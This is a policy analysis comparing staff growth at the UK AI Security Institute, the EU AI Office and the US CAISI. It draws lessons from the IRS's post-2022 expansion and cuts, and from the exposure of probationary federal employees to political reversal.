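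The EU tender also calls for tests that stay private to the Commission, so companies cannot prepare their models for them. An evaluator who works for both the Commission and the companies would know the questions. The regulator could let such an evaluator build tests for one risk and advise companies only on other risks, but it should restrict the final set of questions to its own staff.

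## How fast government AI bodies have grown since 2023

The UK, the EU and the United States had very few in-house AI experts when they began recruiting them in 2023 and 2024. The UK's AISI passed 100 technical staff within about three years. The EU AI Office took about two years to reach the size the European Commission had announced at the start. CAISI, the US testing centre, has lost three directors since the beginning of 2025 and has about an eighth of AISI's budget.

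Published headcounts are not always comparable, because some cover everyone who works for a body and others only its technical staff. At AISI, the total is roughly twice the number of technical staff, or more.

### AISI tripled its technical staff in 15 months

AISI began as a taskforce in June 2023. It made its first research hires within eleven weeks and announced in October 2023 that it had tripled its research capacity. Neither fact gives a useful growth rate, because its department, DSIT, had started with a single AI researcher. The taskforce's main indicator was an unusual one, the team's combined years of frontier AI experience, which rose from 150 in November 2023 to 168 in January 2024, according to Hogarth (2024) in *AI Safety Institute*.

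A usable series begins in February 2024, when Hogarth counted 23 technical researchers. The May 2024 figure in the table comes from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the August 2025 figures from Transformer, and the June 2026 figures from the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Director AISI*. The growth rates are calculated from the headcounts.

| Date | Technical staff | All staff | Yearly growth in technical staff since the previous date |
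|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 23 | – | – |
| May 2024 | over 30 | – | about 150% |
| August 2025 | about 90 | about 250 | about 140% |
| June 2026 | over 100 | about 200 | 13% or more |

Technical staff tripled in the 15 months to August 2025. That is growth of about 140% a year (3^(12/15) ≈ 2.4), with a doubling time of nine and a half months. The rate is approximate, because the starting count of "over 30" could mean 35, which would lower the rate to 113%. The categories also differ, since the 2024 counts are of "technical researchers" and the later ones are of "technical staff", which may include more engineers. Still, the figures fit AISI's plan. In February 2024 Hogarth was aiming for 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year, and steady growth at this rate from May would have produced about 52.

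AISI grew much faster in percentage terms than the CFPB, which grew 46% in fiscal 2012, but AISI was far smaller. It added about four technical staff a month, net of departures, while the CFPB added more than 25 staff a month across all roles.

Assuming the same steady growth, AISI had about 37 technical staff in August 2024. So at least 53 of its 90 technical staff in August 2025 had joined within the past year, or 1.4 for each longer-serving colleague. AISI probably coped because many of these recruits came from leading AI companies and research groups and already knew how to work with frontier models. A regulator that hired beginners at the same rate would be overwhelmed if they took a year to learn the job.

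Well-known researchers also helped to attract others. Hogarth recalls that in July 2023 a potential recruit doubted the taskforce would ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving, then a senior safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Irving was appointed about six months later. But AISI also lost senior people early on. David Krueger returned to academia after six months. The taskforce had announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October 2023, but by February 2024 she had agreed to work with it in another way.

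### Hiring without open competition

UK departments must normally hire civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition, but the law lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil-service hiring, approve exceptions. With its agreement, ministers can bring in specialists for up to two years to meet an urgent need, according to *Civil Servants*, a ministerial answer to Parliament (Gould, 2025).

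AISI approached the Civil Service Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted to hire were used to going from application to first day in about a week. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the "Class Approvals" scheme the two worked out. The commission let AISI make a small number of appointments to certain types of role without open competition, provided AISI put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported regularly on how it used the approvals, and as the reporting improved, the commission raised the number it allowed. It has since extended the scheme to other organisations.

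The commission also publishes the senior appointments it approves, which makes favouritism easier to spot. One list includes AISI's head of testing, who got a 24-month term (Civil Service Commission, 2025).

Hiring exceptions probably accounted for only part of AISI's growth, at least at first. DSIT's *Response* to a question about its hiring lists three exceptions in August 2024, which the department called typical, and says many recent ones were for technical staff at AISI. Three a month is 36 a year for the whole department, while AISI alone was adding about 48 technical staff a year. AISI must have hired its other technical staff through ordinary competition, or after the commission raised the limit.

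### Why AISI's growth slowed

At its earlier growth rate, AISI would have had about 187 technical staff by June 2026. Instead it had "over 100", a phrase that DSIT (2026) and AISI's website also use. The true number may be well above 100, but even 130 would mean that growth had fallen to 55% a year.

The total headcount is less certain. In May 2026 The New York Times gave AISI "roughly 100 employees". The job advertisement a few weeks later describes an organisation of about 200 people, more than 100 of them technical, so the newspaper's figure almost certainly covers only technical staff. Transformer's total of 250 for August 2025 is harder to reconcile with the advertisement. If both totals covered the same kinds of staff, AISI would have cut its non-technical staff from about 160 to 100 in ten months while still hiring researchers. More likely, only the larger total includes contractors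 or secondees.

According to the 2026 figures, half of AISI's staff are technical, compared with 36% in 2025. The 36% share is probably the better guide for a regulator, which needs more lawyers and inspectors.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) may have had few posts left to fill. In October 2026 it listed eight openings, and half only invited expressions of interest. A body short of applicants would normally advertise more jobs, though it might also give up on posts it could not fill. AISI's funding was £66 million a year, which would probably not have paid for another tripling of its staff. That month the government announced a further £120 million for it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This is almost two years' funding at the current rate, so faster hiring may resume.

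Fixed terms would also have slowed net growth. If half of the 90 technical staff were on two-year terms, more than 20 terms would end each year.

AISI's leadership also changed during 2026. In June, when Adam Beaumont was interim director, it advertised for a permanent director to run the institute jointly with its chief research officer. In July the new government of Andy Burnham disbanded DSIT, and Computer Weekly quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warning that any such reorganisation would take 12 months. Henry de Zoete had become director by 7 September, when the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained to him that AISI had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. By late November he shared the title of director with Nate Burnikell, as their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) shows.

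Jade Leung, who had helped build AISI's technical teams, stepped down as its full-time chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons. She became its part-time vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Most of these changes came after growth had slowed, so they cannot have caused the slowdown, but they could delay a recovery.

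### The EU AI Office reached its planned size late

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff. In September 2025 it had more than 125, according to Transformer, and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. But by mid-2026 it had only passed 140, according to a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office therefore grew by only about 12% net in most of a year. It may have left posts empty, or filled them and lost other people.

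Only about half the office's staff work in the two units that do most of the enforcement, one for regulation and compliance and one for the safety of the most advanced models. On 2 August 2026 the office gained powers to demand documents, evaluate models and fine their providers. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the two units at 71 people combined as enforcement began.

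Counts of the safety unit's staff differ slightly. The Commission told parliament that the unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 in late July. The New York Times counted about 40 in late September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). People may have joined or left between the counts, or the Commission may have included posts it was still filling. By any of these counts, the unit is less than half the size of AISI's technical staff.

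A fourth figure needs more correction. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was expanding with "an additional 38 people". If 38 new employees had started that week, the two units would have grown by more than half, and the other counts show no such jump. The number is close to the existing size of the safety unit and to the roughly 40 posts that the Commission plans to fill in 2027, so McNeil probably mistook one of these for new staff already in place.

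### Why the AI Office hires slowly

Besides the citizenship rule, the office is under pressure to balance its staff across 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that this goal is probably an unwritten political wish rather than a formal quota. It can still delay an appointment if the best remaining candidates come from a country already well represented in the office.

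The selection process for the 2027 posts shows why hiring takes time. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), candidates had to submit a form by 8 September 2026 and register in a separate database run by the EU's personnel selection office. They need thorough knowledge of one EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second. When a post becomes vacant, managers search the forms for the best matches and may invite those people to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Neither step guarantees a job offer. Since the posts will open during 2027, a candidate who met the deadline could wait from four months to more than a year for one to open.

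Funding for the 40 posts isn't certain either, because it depends on the EU's 2027 budget and its next long-term budget. The Commission also reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment, which gives researchers with other offers little reason to wait.

The Commission hires successful applicants as contract agents, temporary staff whose one-year first contract can be extended to a total of six years. Such contracts are unattractive to someone with a permanent job elsewhere, but AISI also recruits many people for only two years, so short contracts cannot explain much of the difference between the two bodies.

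Senior vacancies did more harm. In September 2025 the office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. By the end of July 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. The appointment came between nine and 19 months after applications closed. Irving's arrival at AISI suggests that a respected senior researcher can attract others, so an agency that leaves a top post empty for long may also miss out on several junior recruits.

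The office has nonetheless attracted some strong specialists. It hired 27 technology specialists after two recruitment rounds in 2024. Jan Brauner, the first member of the safety unit, came from Oxford and the think tank RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI.

### Calls for 160 or 200 staff

Critics have asked for a larger AI Office almost since it opened, but their figures refer to different groups of staff. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone. In a later open letter, eight think tanks asked the Commission to expand its enforcement team from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). That target appears to cover only the safety unit, which has 36 people in Stan's count. The office's own plan for 2025 would also have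 brought it to 160, but that figure included all its staff.

| Proposal | Staff it covers | Comparable number in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About 160 by the end of 2025 (the office's plan) | Whole office | over 140 |
| At least 200 (Voss) | Compliance and safety units | 71 |
| 160 by 2030 (eight think tanks) | Enforcement team, apparently the safety unit | 36 |

To meet the think tanks' target of growing from 36 to 160 people by the end of 2030, staff numbers would have to rise by about 40% a year, far below AISI's growth rate in 2024 and 2025. Voss set no deadline for reaching a minimum of 200. If the Commission filled all 40 posts planned for 2027 and nobody left, the two units would have 111 people, an increase of 56% but still 89 short of that minimum.

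Neither proposal shows how many people the work needs. Transformer counts well over 100 responsibilities for the office, from checking compliance with a code of practice to imposing fines, and some take far more time than others. A better estimate would start from the number of models to evaluate and the staff time each evaluation takes.

### The US centre has had little chance to grow

CAISI has not published a comparable series of headcounts, but its small budget limits how many people it can employ. ABC News and The New York Times put the budget at about $10 million a year, while IFP puts it at $15 million for fiscal 2026. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, $10 million would pay for 28 people and $15 million for 42, if the centre spent nothing on anything else. The low budget is a political choice, because the United States has more frontier AI researchers to recruit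 from than the UK or the EU. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding.

The centre has also been renamed twice since the start of 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Its leaders have changed just as often. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025, when the centre's parent agency, NIST, had no permanent director either, as Fortune (2025) reported. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 but left within days. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The head of NIST has been the centre's acting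 director since.

Burns's removal could make it harder for the centre to recruit from AI companies, where AISI found its chief scientist and chief technology officer. If a past job at Anthropic can end a director's appointment within days, other people from AI companies have reason to stay away.

The request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office could help or hurt the centre. Supporters told the Associated Press that closer contact with the president might bring it more prominence and money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. Whatever the reason they stopped, researchers who want to publish would probably find the centre less attractive now.

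### What explains the differences

A lack of money clearly held back the US centre, but funding explains less of the gap between AISI and the AI Office. AISI began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. But the AI Office could still afford over 140 people, and the gap is partly due to its assigning fewer than a third of them to the safety unit.

Eligibility rules probably matter more. AISI opens many technical roles, which are the hardest to fill, to nearly all nationalities, though its director's job is open mainly to British, Irish, Commonwealth and some other European citizens. Siddhi Pal, the policy researcher, told Transformer that Europe's own pool of AI experts is so small that the AI Office would struggle to hire more people even if it had the capacity.

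AISI's founders also won early exemptions from ordinary hiring procedures. The institute describes itself as a start-up inside government, and its deal with the Civil Service Commission partly justifies that description. The EU could copy parts of this approach. For instance, if experts tested candidates in advance and listed the suitable ones, the AI Office could make offers as soon as a post opened.

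The two bodies also do different work. AISI is a research organisation that can choose which risks to study and which experiments to run. By mid-2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models. The AI Office has to carry out every duty the AI Act gives it and defend its decisions in court. Three of the four kinds of job in its latest recruitment call are legal, paralegal and operations roles. Research probably attracts scientists more easily than enforcement does. A research body can also do useful work with whichever specialists join, while an enforcement body that lacks a lawyer or a cybersecurity expert must find one.

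AISI has hiring freedoms but cannot compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its access to unreleased models is under threat. They also count ten other countries with similar institutes, all of which may compete with AISI for researchers. The AI Office can demand access by law but has far fewer people to use it. No government has yet given one body both AISI's hiring freedoms and the AI Office's powers, so it is uncertain whether an AI regulator could grow its technical staff by anything like 140% a year.

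## The expansion and contraction of the US tax agency after 2022

In August 2022 Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, $79.4 billion to spend by September 2031. This was in addition to its yearly budget and more than six times as large. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the agency's yearly funding fell by about 15% after inflation between fiscal 2012 and 2019, and its staff by 12% between 2012 and 2022. If a lack of money was holding the agency back, the new law should have fixed the problem.

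The IRS also had a much easier task than a new agency. It already had offices, payroll systems, settled legal powers and about 79,000 employees. These included thousands of revenue agents, the accountants who audit complicated tax returns, and they could teach recruits. An AI regulator with the same money but no experienced staff should expect longer delays than the IRS had.

### What Congress gave and took back

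More than half of the money was for enforcement, mainly audits and collecting unpaid tax. The table uses the totals from *Snapshot* (2026) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. The technology row is partly calculated from the other figures.

| Purpose | Original funding | Taken back by March 2026 | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | $45.6 billion | $41.8 billion | $3.8 billion |
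| Technology and operations | about $30.1 billion | $11.7 billion | about $18.4 billion |
| Taxpayer services | $3.2 billion | – | $3.2 billion |
| Energy tax credits and other | about $0.5 billion | – | about $0.5 billion |
| Total | $79.4 billion | $53.5 billion | $25.9 billion |

Congress took back $1.4 billion in June 2023, $20.2 billion in March 2024, another $20.2 billion in 2025, and $11.7 billion in early 2026. The first three cuts removed 92% of the enforcement money. Government Executive's *IRS says 33% staff increase over two years will help* (2023) reports that by October 2023 the agency had spent 0.2% of its enforcement funds, largely because it had not yet hired the people the money was meant to pay. Congress could therefore cancel most of the fund without dismissing anyone, which made it easier to cut.

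The IRS also used some of the new money to cover ordinary costs. In fiscal 2023, it spent $3.5 billion from the fund, including nearly $2 billion on these costs, according to TIGTA's *Quarterly Snapshot* (2024). By March 2026, it had spent a total of $16.5 billion from the fund, including $5.1 billion on ordinary costs.

### Two years of growth and one of cuts

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Government Executive and TIGTA. The later figures come from Federal News Network's *IRS workforce surpasses 100,000 employees, but faces ‘war of attrition’ retaining staff* (2025), Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season challenges at IRS* and Fox Business' *IRS CEO addresses staffing concerns*.

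| Date | Staff | Change since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 79,000 | – |
| September 2023 | 89,800 | +14% |
| September 2024 | over 100,000 | +11% |
| January 2025 | about 102,000 | +2% |
| December 2025 | about 74,000 | −27% |
| April 2026 | about 72,000 | −3% |

Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that by October 2026 the agency had hired more than 4,000 people that year, but that its headcount had barely changed.

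The IRS passed 100,000 employees in 2024, although its commissioner, Danny Werfel, had aimed to reach that number by 2027. But the first year's hiring figures overstate how many new people joined. TIGTA's *Communication Breakdowns, Hiring Volume Surges, and Aging System Integration Challenges* (2024) counts about 31,000 hires in fiscal 2023, up from almost 22,000 the year before. Nearly half of the 31,000 were existing IRS employees changing jobs. Outside hires rose by only 10%, from 14,790 to 16,262, and about a third of them replaced people who had left.

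The personnel office struggled with the volume. Direct hire took 63 days on average in fiscal 2022. The next year the agency used it for more than twice as many outside recruits, and the average rose to 82 days. The average for the ordinary route fell from 111 days to 95, but far fewer people went through it. The average for all outside recruits fell only from 92 days to 85. Personnel staff took 44 days to review ordinary outside applications, against a target of 15, partly because some reviewers could not tell which applicants were qualified. Many recruits then had to wait for a laptop, according to *IRS Was Tardy Giving Many New Hires the Work Equipment They Needed* (Bramwell, 2026).

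### Revenue agents came later

Most of the early recruits went into customer service, where people can learn to answer common questions fairly quickly. Revenue agents need substantial accounting training before they apply. The IRS planned to hire 3,833 of them in fiscal 2023 but recruited 34 in the first six months, according to Government Executive's *Applications for revenue-generating IRS jobs are ‘far below’ agency goals* (2024). TIGTA found that too few people applied and that people with the right background were generally scarce.

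Federal News Network reported that the IRS could use direct hire for up to 10,000 enforcement and customer service staff from November 2022, and that OPM was helping it recruit up to 3,000 revenue agents. These steps could not increase the number of accountants available to hire.

Recruitment of revenue agents picked up in fiscal 2024. Their number rose by 22% in the division that audits small businesses and by 51% in the one that audits large companies, according to Fox Rothschild's *IRS Increased Audits of High Income Individuals During FY2024* (2025). Total audit and collection staff grew from 20,098 to 27,217, roughly 70% of the agency's net growth that year.

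A 51% increase means at least one newcomer for every two existing agents in the large-company division. The agency was not ready to train that many recruits. It had promised Congress an "IRS University" to centralize its training, but TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Leverage the Most Effective Training for Revenue Agents* (2023) found that the university had no courses for revenue agents a year after the funding law passed. The audit divisions' own courses for recruits did not cover wealthy taxpayers, although the Treasury secretary had told the agency to focus new enforcement money on them.

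The divisions had to supply experts to write and teach the university's courses. In December 2024 the National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers' interests inside the IRS, still considered the agency's training unready for the influx (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2024).

### What the added staff changed

Telephone service improved first. The agency answered nearly 90% of calls in 2023, up from 10% in 2022, and it also opened or reopened 42 local help centres. The new staff account for much of the improvement, but pandemic backlogs had made 2022 an unusually bad year, so service would probably have improved somewhat without the extra staff.

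Audit results were mixed. These figures come from Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), which describes an August 2026 TIGTA report.

| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Audits started, incomes above $400,000 | about 35,000 | about 58,000 | about 43,000 |
| Audits of partnerships started | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
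| Extra tax proposed after audits | $31.9 billion | $29.0 billion | $26.8 billion |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Revenue from collection | $69.8 billion | $82.1 billion | $81.8 billion |
| All enforcement revenue | $86.1 billion | $98.7 billion | $93.8 billion |

Audits of people with high incomes, a Treasury priority, rose by about two-thirds in fiscal 2024, but audits of partnerships, another priority, fell by 66%. TIGTA attributes the fall to a reorganisation, staff moves and training delays, followed by the cuts of 2025. Each audit counts once, whether it is of a small firm or a giant investment fund, so part of the fall could reflect a shift to larger cases. The extra tax that auditors proposed also fell by 9% in 2024 while staff grew by 35%, as one would expect if experienced auditors were busy training new staff.

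The record enforcement revenue of 2024 is weak evidence of what the new staff achieved. Collection, which recovers tax the agency already knows people owe, brought in $12.3 billion more than in 2023. TIGTA attributes the increase mainly to automated letters that the IRS had paused during the pandemic and restarted in February 2024. Audit revenue rose by 41%, but audits often take years to bring in money, so people hired in 2023 and 2024 probably contributed little of the increase. Because of the same delay, the cuts may not explain all of the 35% fall in 2025.

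### Who left in 2025

Between January 2025 and January 2026, 31,273 people left the IRS, about 30% of its staff. The agency had taken two years to add about 21,000 employees. According to TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026), 21,647 of those who left had accepted deferred resignation, which let them stop working but stay on the payroll for months. Another 1,622 took a lump sum, and 8,004 resigned, retired, lost their jobs or left for other reasons.

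The counts for revenue agents and tax examiners come from Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*. Some people appear in more than one row.

| Group | Departures | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue agents | 3,864 | 33% |
| Tax examiners, who check and process returns | 5,001 | 32% |
| Information technology division | 2,497 | 29% |
| Taxpayer services division | 11,330 | 26% |
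| Senior executives | 142 | 46% |

The IRS lost slightly more revenue agents in a year than it had planned to hire in fiscal 2023.

In February and March 2025, the IRS sent dismissal notices to 7,315 probationary employees, mostly recent hires with weaker legal protection. After court challenges, it reinstated those who had not resigned or taken an incentive to leave, but 4,419 still left, making up 14% of all departures. Other recent hires may have left without receiving a notice.

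The agency also lost many of the people who could have trained replacements. According to The Washington Times (2026), about 8,600 of those who left had worked there for at least 21 years, almost twice the number of dismissed recruits who left. In the autumn the IRS tried to lay off another 1,313 people, including 274 at the IRS University, but courts blocked the layoffs.

### The 2026 filing season

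The cuts had little effect on the 2025 filing season, when most Americans submit their tax returns. GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026) explains that the IRS made filing-season staff who accepted deferred resignation stay until mid-May or the end of June. The IRS processed paper returns in 16 days on average, down from 20 in 2024.

By August 2025 the IRS was hiring again. It had approval to hire about 3,500 people to handle calls and letters and 1,900 to process returns. By 1 January 2026 it had hired 66% of the call and letter staff and 3% of the processing staff (Chen 2026, *The Trump administration's IRS cuts undermined filing season performance*). It also invited 1,262 people who had taken deferred resignation to return, and 422 did. In late February, a month into the filing season, it obtained emergency authority to hire 8,000 people quickly.

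To fill the gaps, the IRS moved 1,173 employees into taxpayer services against their will. More than half held senior grades, and many came from information technology or personnel. Chen reports that hundreds failed their first certification exams.

The average wait to reach a person by phone rose from eight minutes in the 2025 filing season to 14 in 2026. Human representatives answered 56% of the calls directed to them, down from 70%. Chen's measure may cover different calls from the one that reached nearly 90% in 2023. The backlog of returns and letters that needed manual work grew by 17%. New tax laws and a six-week government shutdown in autumn 2025 added to the strain, so the cuts do not account for all of the decline in service.

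Most taxpayers noticed little effect from the cuts. The agency processed nearly 139 million individual returns, and the National Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, thought it did "better than expected in most respects" (Bramwell, *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*, 2026). But people who needed help often struggled to get it. The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, credits technology and told Congress that staffing was now ideal, but acknowledged that he had not analysed the workforce (Government Executive, *IRS chief says his agency now has perfect staffing level*, 2026). Electronic filing does let computers handle most simple returns, so the cuts mainly hurt people with problems.

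The damage to audits was greater. The small-business division stopped opening new ones from March to September 2025, and the agency as a whole started 30% fewer audits of individuals than in fiscal 2024. Treasury officials replied that enforcement revenue rose 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. Revenue can rise while audits fall because most enforcement revenue comes from unpaid bills, and the audits not opened in 2025 would have brought in money later.

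### The delay between funding and results

Phone service improved within about a year of the funding law. The audit and collection workforce peaked in September 2024, two years after the law, and a government-wide hiring freeze began four months later. The IRS therefore never had a full year's work from its enlarged audit staff, let alone from a fully trained one. In 2022 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, expected the enforcement money to bring in $204 billion by 2031. It is still unclear whether that estimate was right.

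The budget office expects a similar delay when funding is cut. It estimated that the $11.7 billion cut of 2026 would reduce revenue by $2.7 billion in the first year and by $38.6 billion over ten years. For both the increase and the cut, more than nine-tenths of the expected effect comes after the first year.

A shortage of accountants, slow hiring and unprepared training all delayed audits at once, so the case doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't give a growth rate that an AI regulator could copy. The regulator should be able to recruit faster because it would need about 180 technical staff, not 7,000 more auditors and collectors. But model evaluators resemble revenue agents much more than telephone staff, because few people qualify and experts have to teach them. If evaluators took as long to arrive as the auditors did, a one-year slowdown would end before the regulator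 had its full team, and a three-year slowdown would leave it about a year with that team in place.

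## Political reversal and the exposure of recent hires

The tax agency could send dismissal notices to thousands of recruits because staff on probation have little legal protection. Fast growth leaves an agency with many staff on probation. In the earlier example of an agency growing by 42% a year, up to 81 of its 213 staff (38%) would have served less than a year at the end of the year, and up to 65% less than two years. Staff on fixed terms are even easier to remove, since a new government only has to let the terms run out.

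A young agency also has few allies. States, companies and professional bodies come to depend on an older agency and lobby for it, but a two-year-old AI regulator would deal mostly with companies that might prefer to see it abolished. A sudden budget increase gives opponents an obvious target, and voters tend to associate a new agency with the government that created it, though that can change. President Trump signed the law that created CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in 2018. Two years later he dismissed its first director, who had vouched for the security of the election Trump had just lost.

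### What the law protects

Before dismissing a tenured employee, a US agency normally has to give 30 days' written notice and a chance to reply. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes. An employee on probation gets a short written explanation and can appeal only on a few grounds, such as political discrimination.

Probation lasts a year in most competitive-service jobs, the ordinary kind of federal job. In jobs exempt from the competitive hiring rules, people without veterans' preference usually have to work for two years before they have full appeal rights. An exemption can therefore speed up hiring but double the time new hires spend without those rights. Direct hire avoids this drawback because the jobs it fills remain in the competitive service.

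The next president takes office on 20 January 2029. To have full protection by then, an AI regulator's direct-hire recruits would have to start by January 2028. Most recruits in exempt jobs would have to start by January 2027, before Congress is likely to have passed any of the current bills.

An order Trump signed in April 2025 made probation harder to complete. Employees used to gain job protection automatically at the end of probation unless their agency dismissed them first. Now their jobs end unless the agency certifies that keeping them serves the public interest.

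When an agency abolishes posts, layoff rules rank people in similar jobs by type of appointment, veteran status, length of federal service and performance. Permanent staff with three years' service generally rank above newer staff, who rank above people on fixed terms. Under the regulations in force when the 2025 cuts began, performance ratings could add up to 20 years to someone's credited service. An evaluator with four years' service and top ratings would have 24 credited years, while a colleague with 15 years' service and satisfactory ratings would have 27. If neither was a veteran, the evaluator would be laid off first.

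Established staff have lost some protection too. Law360's *Trump Signs Order Stripping 'Policy' Employee Protections* reports an order removing job protections from certain employees. OPM had estimated that about 50,000 posts would qualify, and an AI regulator's rule-writers could be among them. Another order ended union representation for most federal employees. FEDweek's *Court Lifts Last Remaining Ban on Executive Order against Unions* reports that appeals courts let it take effect, so agencies could lay off staff without honouring contract terms meant to soften layoffs.

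The administration has also argued that the president's constitutional powers override civil service law. A federal judge rejected that argument in October 2026 (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* (Chuzi, 2026) explains why this ruling and a similar one matter to other career staff who received such dismissal letters, though Chuzi represents dismissed employees and so has a stake in the question.

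### The dismissals of February 2025

The government dismissed more than 25,000 probationary employees in early 2025, most of them in February. The Economic Policy Institute reports that Judge William Alsup ordered several departments on 13 March to reinstate the people they had dismissed, and that a second judge issued a similar order. The Supreme Court blocked Alsup's order 26 days later. The Court acted on technical grounds and did not decide whether the dismissals were legal, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally fired thousands of probationary workers*.

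In September 2025 Alsup ruled that OPM had illegally told agencies to dismiss these employees under a false pretence of poor performance (Bogardus (2025), in *Judge rules Trump’s firing of probationary staffers illegal*). He did not order agencies to rehire anyone. According to the union AFSCME, one of the plaintiffs, he told 17 agencies to inform the dismissed employees that their personal performance was not the reason they lost their jobs. Agencies could still dismiss probationary staff if they made the decision themselves and followed the law (National Association of Federal Veterinarians, *Court finds OPM unlawfully directed mass firings*).

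The government has appealed, arguing that OPM acted within its authority and that the workers are "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*. Former employees of two departments instead went to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which held that the dismissals were not layoffs and that it could not review them. Doubleday (2026), in *Fired DHS, Interior probationary workers challenge MSPB ruling*, reports that they took the case to another appeals court in July 2026. Both appeals appear undecided.

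The ruling that the dismissals were illegal took seven months and did not reinstate anyone. A regulator's evaluators would have found other work long before then.

### The consumer bureau

The table compares three agencies that lost staff after January 2025. The headcounts come from Banking Dive and MeriTalk. The federal workforce as a whole shrank by roughly 11% between January 2025 and January 2026.

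| | Consumer bureau (CFPB) | CHIPS subsidy office | Cyber agency (CISA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Federal Reserve money, up to a legal cap | Multi-year sum voted in 2022 | Yearly budget |
| Staff in January 2025 | about 1,750 | – | about 3,300 |
| Latest count | about 1,100 (July 2026) | – | 2,389 (December 2025) |
| Fall | 37% | about a third, in March 2025 | 28% |

The administration first tried to cut up to 90% of the bureau's staff, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). On 28 March 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the bureau to rehire dismissed staff, restore cancelled contracts and stop layoffs. In April an appeals court briefly let the bureau lay off people it judged unnecessary to its legal duties, then withdrew the permission because the two sides could not agree on how the bureau had to decide who was unnecessary. A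 panel of the court cleared the way for layoffs in August, as Government Executive (2025) reported. The full court set aside the panel's ruling in December, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Grants Rehearing En Banc in NTEU v. CFPB* (2025).

In March 2026 the government proposed a smaller cut, from 1,174 employees to 556, or 53% (U.S. Department of Justice, *Motion to Modify the Stay Pending Appeal*, 2026). Reuters called this a cut of about two-thirds, which is correct relative to the 1,723 posts authorised for fiscal 2025, many of them already empty. The divisions that examine companies and take them to court would shrink by 74%, from 487 people to 127, and the rest of the bureau by 38%.

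In June the full court refused to let the plan start and asked Jackson to consider whether circumstances had changed enough to alter her order, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026). In July both sides asked her to wait for a permanent director. She put the plan on hold until 60 days after the Senate confirms Brian Johnson, or until 3 January 2027 if it has not confirmed him by then. A Senate committee approved Johnson in September on a party-line vote (Williams, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*, 2026).

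Courts blocked mass layoffs for most of the period, but the bureau has still lost more than a third of its staff, many of whom left on their own. More may follow, because in 2026 the bureau told staff outside the Washington area to move to its new headquarters or lose their jobs. Banking Dive reports that the building has space for about 550 people, almost exactly the number in the layoff plan.

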